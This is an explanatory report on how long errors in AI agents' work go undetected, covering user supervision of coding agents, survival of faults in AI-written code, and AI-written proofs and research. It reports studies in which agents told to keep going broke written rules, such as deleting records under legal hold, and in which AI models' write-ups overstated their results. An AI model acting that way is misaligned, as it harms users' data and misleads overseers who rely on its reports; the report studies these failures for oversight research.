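None of these experiments measures how discovery delay changes with the length of a task. Complexity is the closest substitute for length, but Singh and colleagues measured whether developers accepted a fault, not how long it then stayed hidden. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes a closer experiment, in which developers would review an agent's changes by themselves or with one addition: the original request, a short explanation, or the full session record. The researchers would count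 the defects found and time the reviews. In a direct test, researchers would also plant the same fault in a 20-step run and a 400-step run, then follow the people who missed it until they found it.

### Decisions that users objected to later

Real sessions can show which decisions users would have wanted to know about sooner. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done by correcting it, rejecting its approach, reporting a failure or changing a requirement. In one case, the agent's way of cleaning up a session risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

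The researchers cut each log off just before the objection and gave it to an AI monitor. The monitor had to name the decision that the user most needed to confirm and cite one or two passages as evidence. It scored a hit if at least one passage matched the reference evidence, which people had reviewed. The eight models tested scored hits in 34 to 55 of the 100 sessions when they read the raw log, and in 37 to 61 when the researchers first sorted the log into groups, each holding a request, the agent's actions and its response.

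Three of the models did worse on longer logs, averaging 67% on the shortest third of the raw logs and 42% on the longest third. Sorting the longest logs raised the average to 53%. The drop with length fits the earlier finding that AI judges struggle to locate errors in long runs, although the longer sessions may also have been harder for other reasons.

The 61% hit rate doesn't mean that users would have caught 61% of these problems sooner, because no user saw the monitors' warnings. The monitors were also told that every session contained a decision worth raising, whereas in ordinary use they would have to avoid false warnings. The researchers included only objections to something the agent had done since the user's latest request, so the test leaves out decisions that users discovered much later or never questioned.

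### Quiet users and broken rules

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt an assumption in the formula for expected waits, that the rate of misbehavior does not depend on the amount of checking. They gave agents three tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. In every task, the agent could instead stop and report the problem.

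The researchers told some agents to keep going until they had finished, and repeated this whenever an agent tried to stop early. They also gave some of those agents one of four scripted users, who replied each time the agent completed a step of its plan. The silent user sent only a note that there was no response. The assenting user told the agent to continue, the delegating user added "I trust you", and the questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

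| Condition | Rule broken, three open models | Rule broken, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no extra pressure to finish | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, told to keep going | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user, told to keep going | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user, told to keep going | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user, told to keep going | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user, told to keep going | 41.7% | 2.1% |

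The evidence only partly supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that violations stay high whenever users are quiet. The open models clearly broke rules more often with a delegating user (94 of 144 runs) than with a questioning one (60). With a silent user they broke rules in 68 runs, close enough to 60 that the difference could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna broke a rule in only one to eight of 48 runs with each kind of user, too few to rank the kinds of user reliably. The users followed scripts, and most real tasks can be finished within the rules, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in general.

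The questioning user needed no expertise and never mentioned the rule, so being asked for a reason may have been enough to make some agents reconsider. Instructing agents to keep notes on what they were doing and why had a weaker effect. With no user present, this instruction cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, while a questioning user cut them to 25.0%. One of the three models kept the notes but broke rules just as often.

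If less supervision does lead to more faults, cutting back on it increases the number of hidden faults in two ways, because agents commit more faults and people catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 4% of 1,000 runs contain a fault, and people supervise a fifth of the runs and catch half of the faults in them. They catch 4 of the 40 faults and miss 36. If they then supervise half as many runs and the agents commit 50% more faults, they catch 3 of 60 and miss 57. The wait for the first catch grows by only a third, because there are more faults to find, but the number of hidden faults grows by more than half. The team would also see fewer reported faults and might conclude that its agents had improved.

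This applies only to supervision during a run, since reading the log afterwards can't change what the agent did. Users seem to supervise runs less as they gain experience. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

### Checking outside the laboratory

Participants in most of these experiments knew their job was to judge the work, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, half of the answers were wrong. Someone whose agent is usually right has less reason to stay alert. Several participants said they wouldn't put in as much effort in daily life, and one said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

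*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 developers, and 61% reported demanding more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes were reviewed less often in public AI research projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, and below 30% for accounts classed as running fleets of agents. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024. Comments on other code had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 rate, so AI authorship can't be the only reason for the decline.

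If reviewers caught 54% of the faults in the work they checked, as in the third study, they would stop about 43% of all faults by reviewing 80% of changes, but only 16% by reviewing 30%. Code review and web errands are different tasks, so these figures are only illustrative. Companies can also keep agents' work short enough for people to follow. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

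In other ways, the experiments may understate how well people check agents' work. Participants judged tasks they hadn't chosen, under time pressure, and the results didn't affect them. A real user knows more about what they wanted and often gets a second chance to notice a mistake. For example, a family that trusted the agent's estimate of the aquarium's youth ticket price would learn the real price at the ticket desk.

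## Code histories: how long faults in AI-written code last

Software projects keep dated records of mistakes that got past everyone who checked them. Programmers save their work in commits, which record the lines changed, the time, and the name of the person credited with the change. To add work to a shared project, they usually open a pull request, a set of commits that others can review before someone merges it into the main program. Many projects publish their whole history, so researchers can often find both the commit that introduced a faulty line and the commit that removed it.

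### Dating a fault

Researchers can trace faults forwards or backwards. Working forwards, they run an automatic checker on the code before and after each commit, note any new warnings, and look for the same warnings in later versions. This covers any fault the checker recognizes, whether or not a person noticed it. Working backwards, they start from a commit that fixed a bug and trace the faulty line to its origin with git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line. This finds only bugs that somebody has already noticed and that mattered enough to fix.

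They also need to know which changes an AI system wrote. Some agents commit under their own account, and others add a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" to the commit message or a tag to the developer's name. Some leave only a settings file in the project. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million project histories for all these traces. In data up to late 2025, the account name alone identified 28,154 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157. Studies that miss AI-written commits usually count them as human-written, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

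Older faults have had more time to disappear than recent ones, so counting how many are left is misleading. Survival analysis corrects for this by including each fault only for as long as researchers could observe it. Suppose a project has had ten faults. Two disappear at the age of 5 days, which leaves 80%. Four others entered the code only 20 days ago, so they count only up to that age. One of the remaining four disappears at 60 days, which reduces the 80% by a quarter, so an estimated 60% of faults last longer than 60 days. The estimate would be 70% if all ten were counted throughout, and 50% if the four recent ones were left out.

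Researchers often compare two groups using a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.83 for AI-written lines means that people change them at a 17% lower rate than human-written lines of the same age.

### Still there months later

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public projects. They tracked 464,900 issues to the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% were still there.

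| Time since the issue entered the code | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The roughly constant share of surviving issues across age groups suggests that most removals happen within three months and that issues still present after that tend to stay. If people removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the oldest ones would be left. However, the age groups come from different periods and mixes of projects, so comparing them is only a rough guide to what happens to an issue over time. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about 86% of the issues were real and that the method was right about 85% of the time on whether an issue had survived.

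Most of the issues that the assistants introduced were minor. Code smells, which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, made up 89.3% of them, bugs 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. The 22.7% survival rate covers all three, so we can infer little from it about the serious ones. If every security issue and 19% of the other issues had survived, the overall rate would still be about 22.7%.

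Liu and colleagues found that the assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced more bugs than they fixed and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Counting only the assistants' own commits, bugs and security issues are therefore accumulating in these projects, though this doesn't show how long any one of them lasts.

How long each fault lasted varied widely. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote code that silently ignored every error while loading a file. The developers fixed it within hours, after comments from an automated reviewer. In Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after it was added. Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web data, had an undefined variable that caused an error whenever that part of the program ran, and its maintainer fixed it after 42 days. In December 2024, the coding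 agent Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, and it was still there in the latest version.

The harmless unused variable disappeared much sooner than the undefined variable, which caused errors. An automatic checker can flag both, but if nobody runs one or reads its warnings, an undefined variable may go unnoticed until someone uses that part of the program. Liu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show that harmless faults usually disappear first.

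### Removal is not discovery

A fault can stay in the code long after someone discovers it, because developers may put off fixing it or decide that it isn't worth fixing. The web request with no time limit is a well-known kind of risk, so the project's maintainers may have seen it and left it alone. Some of the 22.7% of issues that survived could be faults that people already know about.

A fault can also disappear without anyone discovering it. Suppose the hospital group in the earlier example had replaced its reporting program on day 40 for some other reason. The code history would show that the faulty join lasted 40 days, but nobody would have noticed the mistake, and the manager would still believe the old figures. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file that contained it.

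Such accidental removals could be common, because people change code for many reasons. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) classified the commits that changed agent-written lines and found that only 35.6% were bug fixes. A slightly larger share added features or improved the code in other ways. A fault in code that changes often may therefore disappear quickly even if it is very hard to notice.

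Some commit messages are better evidence of discovery. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (*AI-Generated Code Issues*, 2026) searched public commits for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and found 914 candidates, which they checked by hand. A developer who writes such a message must already have discovered the fault and traced it to an AI tool. But most developers who fix an AI system's mistake probably don't mention the AI, and even an explicit message doesn't show how long the developer had known about the fault.

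### Comparisons with human-written code

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. They compared agent-written and human-written lines within the same project, giving each pull request equal weight. People changed the agents' lines less often, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The rates did not differ in the first two weeks, but after 90 days the ratio was 0.65.

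Agents' code may have lasted longer because it was good, because it was in parts of the program that change less often, or because its faults took longer to surface. The researchers reasoned that bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to agents' code if its faults were surfacing late. The shares were similar, at 35.6% for agents and 32.5% for people, so they saw no sign of late-surfacing faults. This is a weak test because an undiscovered fault doesn't lead to a bug fix, so the study provides little evidence about faults that take longer than its observation period to surface.

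The result also depends on the method. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers tried 88 versions of the analysis. For code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, the direction of the result held up well. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people changed its code sooner than human code, but only three did once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

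Studies that count corrections find more of them in AI-written code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for up to a year. People and agents changed AI-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but corrected the AI-written lines at a 49% higher rate, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5% to 112%. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also reran this design on its own data and found that the result depended on how the researchers identified corrections.

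Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that fixed a specific earlier one within 30 days. People labeled a sample of the possible fixes, and an AI model classified the rest. Agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with human pull requests in the same projects. When an agent's pull request was fixed, the same agent opened the fix about 70% of the time, but it's unclear from the record whether the agent found the fault or a person noticed it and asked for a fix.

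Reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change, show a different pattern. Khosravani and Mockus found that people reverted commits by two coding agents, Claude Code and Aider, less often than human commits in the same projects, but reverted commits by a third agent, OpenHands, more often. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that people reverted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones. According to *Will It Survive?*, the same study found more reverts for Devin.

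| What the study counted | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 (*Will It Survive?*) | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days (Xia and Miller) | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Claude Code commits reverted (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.1% | 1.6% |
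| OpenHands commits reverted (Khosravani and Mockus) | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider commits reverted (Khosravani and Mockus) | 0.17% | 0.90% |

The low revert rate for Claude Code is consistent with the higher rates of fixes, because developers can repair a small mistake without undoing the whole change, and the studies cover different agents. Only 130 of the 6,774 agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started with came from Claude Code.

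These rates don't show what share of the faults people found. Suppose developers find and fix four of the eight faults in 100 AI-written changes within a month, and two of the three faults in 100 human-written changes. They fixed twice as many faults in the AI-written changes, but found only half of the faults there, compared with two-thirds in the human-written changes. Similarly, a low revert rate could mean that there are few serious faults or that people are missing them.

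The timing of fixes gives some evidence about how long faults go unnoticed. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week, for agents and people alike. In Xia and Miller's study, corrections of AI-written code outpaced corrections of human-written code in the first few weeks, and the gap then stayed roughly constant. If faults in AI-written code usually took months longer to surface, the gap should have kept widening. This is mildly reassuring about faults that surface within a few months, but not about those that take years.

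### Errors caught before a commit

Code histories leave out the mistakes that an agent makes and corrects before saving its work. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied such mistakes in a 21,000-line program for analyzing Apple software. Claude wrote all the code and tests over several weeks, while a person gave 678 instructions. Leith searched the full session transcripts for cases where a test failed, Claude edited something, and the test then passed. He excluded cases where Claude broke the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail.

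Claude generated code 105 times, and in 15 cases (14.3%) the tests caught a real error before any commit. Eight of the errors were in the tests themselves, three came from not updating old tests after a correct change, and only four were in the program's own code. None of the 15 would appear in a study based on commits.

Leaving out such errors makes the typical discovery delay look longer than it is. If tests catch four errors within minutes and a fifth reaches users and takes 60 days to find, the average delay is about 12 days, but a commit history would show only the 60-day delay. Better testing could even raise the recorded average, as in the earlier example of a developer who fixes mostly quick faults. Leith's study can't show how many errors the tests missed, and it covers only one program.

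### Security flaws and older bugs

People also took a long time to find faults before AI wrote much code. Kim and Whitehead, in *How Long Did It Take to Fix Bugs?* (2006), traced bugs in two open-source programs, ArgoUML and PostgreSQL, and found that a typical bug lasted about 200 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects lasted longer, about four years on average. The average ranged from about two years in the browser Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, entered the code at the end of 2011 and became public in April 2014.

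These figures also measure the time to a fix, so they have the same limits as the newer ones. They also can't be compared directly with the 42 days in the Firecrawl case. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential pattern, in which a remaining flaw has the same chance of being removed each month, however old it is. If security flaws in AI-written code follow the same pattern with the same four-year average, developers will remove only about 22% of them in the first year, and those will have lasted just under six months on average. Early data on AI-written code would therefore show short lifetimes even if developers were fixing flaws no faster than before.

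*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker from Georgia Tech's SSLab, collects security flaws that AI tools introduced. It starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, uses git blame to find the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for signs of an AI tool. AI models then check whether the commit really caused the flaw. By March 24, 2026, the tracker had scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 published flaws to AI-written code. It rated 43 of the 78 high or critical.

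The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. This could reflect more AI-written code, better detection, or the discovery of older flaws. The true numbers are probably much higher. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech cites OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 security advisories. It appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of AI have disappeared from its history, and the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases.

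Counts of flaws don't show how long people took to find them. For the many flaws that have an identifier in CVE, a public catalog, the date the identifier was reserved would help. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a vendor reserves the identifier once it has accepted a report or confirmed the flaw, often before the public knows about it. Someone must therefore have found the flaw by that date. The time from the commit that introduced the flaw to the reservation date would measure discovery delay better than the time to a fix, although it would still leave out flaws that nobody has found, including old ones that AI tools may soon uncover.

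### Large and difficult changes

None of these studies measures whether faults in larger or harder changes take longer to discover. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest, finding that among agent pull requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. The number of commits is a rough sign of difficulty, since hard work may take a developer or agent many attempts to get ready to merge. But they measured how often a fix was needed, not how long the faults took to discover. The study also covers only 30 days, so it misses any faults in difficult changes that surface later.

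*Will It Survive?* tried to predict when someone would next change a file that an agent had worked on, choosing among four periods from less than a day to more than a month. The best models scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The most useful clue was how often people had changed the file in the previous three months. This fits the incident records, where people found problems sooner in places they were already watching, although a change to a file doesn't mean that anyone found a fault. The size of the agent's change was not among the clues.

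Both studies use pull requests from before August 2025, when agents handled much shorter tasks than they do now. To test the effect of task length, researchers could trace bug fixes back to the agent sessions that introduced the bugs, then compare the length of each session with the time until someone reported the bug. Leith's data links commits to sessions for one program, but most public code histories contain only the commits.

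## AI-written proofs, papers and experiments: how fast errors are found

Research is some of the longest and most expert work that people now give to AI systems, and parts of it are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, but an expert has to read a proof in ordinary prose line by line. To check an experiment, a researcher may have to run it again, and no experiment can quickly settle whether a research question was worth asking. If the difficulty of checking work affects how long errors go unnoticed more than the length of the work does, errors should last longest in judgments about what to study.

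### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean, introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. The user writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks the proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on. If a sign error breaks a step in a proof, the kernel rejects the proof, so the check catches the error as soon as somebody runs it.

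AI has made such checks much less work to prepare. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can now verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project blog where the piece appeared, comments that he probably wouldn't have believed this in 2024.

However, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Someone could easily forget to write "positive" in the Lean version. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false. People would soon discover this mistake because nobody could prove the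 statement.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) made one deliberately in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. Karazoupis used this to write a version of the conjecture that the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 up. Six kernels accepted the proof. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was correct only for 6.

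A careful reader could spot the trick in Karazoupis's statement, but some statements are too long to check this way. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project knows of nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

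Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could check the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can itself have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan traced the error three days later to a bug that let the kernel accept a contradiction. Lean's developers had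 a fix ready within an hour of the report.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel, because Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had since fixed. Using two kernels still helps, because an error has to get past both, but only if people keep both up to date.

The delay was only three days, probably in large part because the Collatz conjecture is famous. A disproof would astonish mathematicians, so they had good reason to look for a trick. A false proof of a minor lemma might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and the bug itself was in the kernel before anyone exploited it. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three other such bugs, which developers have since found by having AI attack the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them, according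 to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Rechecking protects against a programming mistake in one kernel, but not against a misleading statement like Karazoupis's.

### Five experts and one theorem

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came with Lean code. Five outside experts reviewed it before the public could see it.

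Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that on November 3 they were still checking whether the formal definitions and statement matched the standard ones. They planned to release the Lean proof first and the 1,147 pages of prose later (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). On November 9, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they said they were putting the Lean proof online (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

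The review found a fault in the formal theorem OpenAI had offered, which Douglas and colleagues described in their statement of November 25 as at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The kernel could not have detected this weakness, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid.

The fault was therefore found within a month of the announcement, though the committee's statements don't give a more exact date. That is fast for an argument of more than a thousand pages, but the reviewers included some of the leading experts on Yang–Mills theory, and very few theorems will ever get that much attention.

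The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof depends on. A proof checker can't detect this either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that in August mathematicians had accused OpenAI of breaking the field's academic norms in a previous set of results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of those results and would make small updates that week.

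### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. One of the withdrawn manuscripts has the date September 18 in its file name, so the error may have existed for 19 days, although outside readers had only the last day to find it.

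None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence for the value of Lean, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed in one of them.

By the Xena Project's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could assume that a computer has checked the main result.

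In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported four days after the release that 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. Including the withdrawn proofs, 17 had known faults, a small share of the total. That share may understate the error rate, because nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and one mathematician spending a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. The model had used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

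Some manuscripts will also get more attention than others. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI had rerun the check within days. A manuscript on a problem that only a dozen people study may go months before anyone reads it carefully.

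Errors can also spread from one manuscript to another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which concerns whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. An error in either could invalidate the paper, as the sign error did to the two manuscripts that depended on it. This dependence may also help people find errors, because anyone checking the Hilbert paper has a reason to read the other two.

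OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, set out a protocol for revising the papers, and the public repository includes a history of withdrawals and corrections. In a few years, researchers could use that history to compare how long errors lasted in manuscripts with and without Lean code. As with bug fixes, they would need the date when someone first reported each error as well as the date of the correction.

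### A correct theorem with a faulty explanation

Suppose the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof. The theorem is then true, but the prose version of the proof can still contain errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrated this with a simple problem. They asked an AI model to translate into Lean a proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

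Their deliberately wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the code compiled and the faulty argument appeared to have passed.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared the prose and the code of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found places where the two prove different things. In one lemma, the prose states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the prose still needs ordinary peer review because the Lean check provides no evidence that it's right, though they don't claim that it's wrong.

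Such errors could go unnoticed for a long time because most mathematicians learn a method from the prose. Someone who borrows the four-derivative lemma for another paper would rely on a claim that the kernel never checked, and the "verified" label gives them less reason to check it. Finding a mismatch can be quick once somebody looks. GPT-6 Astra found this one in less than three and a half minutes, though the researchers had told it which lemma concerned them.

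An audit by a small website suggests that mismatches between proofs and their written descriptions are common when nobody looks for them. The site had published 26 Lean files with written descriptions of what they proved, and it compared the two after reading the Xena Project's advice. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that 13 written statements claimed more than the files proved, although six kernels had accepted all 26 files. As with Anthropic's break-ins, the evidence had been available all along, and someone else's publication prompted the search.

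### Experiments that people can rerun

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but an experimental paper leaves out most of what happened. If an agent reports that a new training method raised a model's score by three points, the reader has to trust that it ran the experiment, measured the score properly and didn't choose the best of twenty attempts. Running the code again can expose a made-up number or a lucky result, but if the agent accidentally trained the model on the test questions, a second run will produce the same inflated score.

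In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Neither model had seen the human method. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

Epoch AI could put the results in perspective because it knew how much improvement was possible. Someone who read only the write-ups might have concluded that the models had made real progress. A reader who has the underlying measurements can catch an overstatement with little effort by comparing them with the text. Learning that a much better method exists takes more work, and in this case people had already done the research needed to find it.

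Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had agents do all the engineering on two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. Those people then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two studies are too few to estimate how often agent-written research fails. The choice of judges is more informative, because they had worked on the same questions and knew what a good answer would look like and where the difficulties lay.

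Finding a fault this way takes an unusual amount of time and background knowledge. Most people who give research to an agent don want to do it themselves, and a new question has no original authors to consult. A less informed reviewer may have only a rough expectation to compare the work with, like the Anthropic researcher who opened the agents' shared notebook because progress seemed slow. An experiment could better measure how much time and knowledge reviewers need by giving the same agent-written studies to groups with different amounts of each and counting the faults each group found.

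### How long errors last in published papers

Errors in human research also last a long time, and retraction dates give a rough baseline. Steen, Casadevall and Fang, in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013), studied 2,047 retracted biomedical articles and found that they were retracted an average of about 33 months after publication. The average was about 50 months for articles published in or before 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster at retracting articles, but the later articles had also had less time to be retracted.

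Errors can be found much sooner when many people are reading. Science Chronicle (2025) reports on a study of COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints, which authors post before peer review, and 139 days for journal articles. Readers could comment publicly on a preprint as soon as it appeared. Part of the gap may come from journals taking longer to act on complaints.

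OpenAI's one-day withdrawal was fast compared with these figures, but it was the first from a very large and widely discussed release. By early December the manuscripts had been public for only 60 days, so any errors that take longer than that to find had not yet been found.

Other researchers may build on a faulty paper before its errors are found. In May 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT had large positive effects on students' learning. By the time the journal retracted it over doubts about the reliability of its findings, other papers had cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

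AI-assisted papers can contain invented references, a kind of error that was once rare. In July 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included a report that an award-winning scholar of Korea was accused of using citations that AI had made up. Checking whether a reference exists usually takes a minute or two with a search engine, so if an invented one goes unnoticed for months, probably nobody checked. Software could check every reference before publication. Invented results are much harder to catch because a made-up number in a table looks like any other number, and a reader may need the raw data to tell the difference.

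### Judging what is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models judge which experiments are worth running. Models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the researchers compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time.

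With 92 pairs, luck could easily move a score ten percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. In mathematics, by contrast, AI models improved greatly over the same period. A larger set of pairs could still reveal some progress on TASTE.

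The human figure matters more for discovery delay. If people disagree with the experts' label on almost a quarter of pairs, a reviewer who objects to an AI system's choice may be mistaken. The table uses a hypothetical AI system that makes 1,000 choices between proposals, 100 of them bad, and a reviewer who examines every choice and flags the ones that seem wrong. It assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad choices.

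| How often the reviewer is right | Bad choices flagged | Good choices flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 92% |
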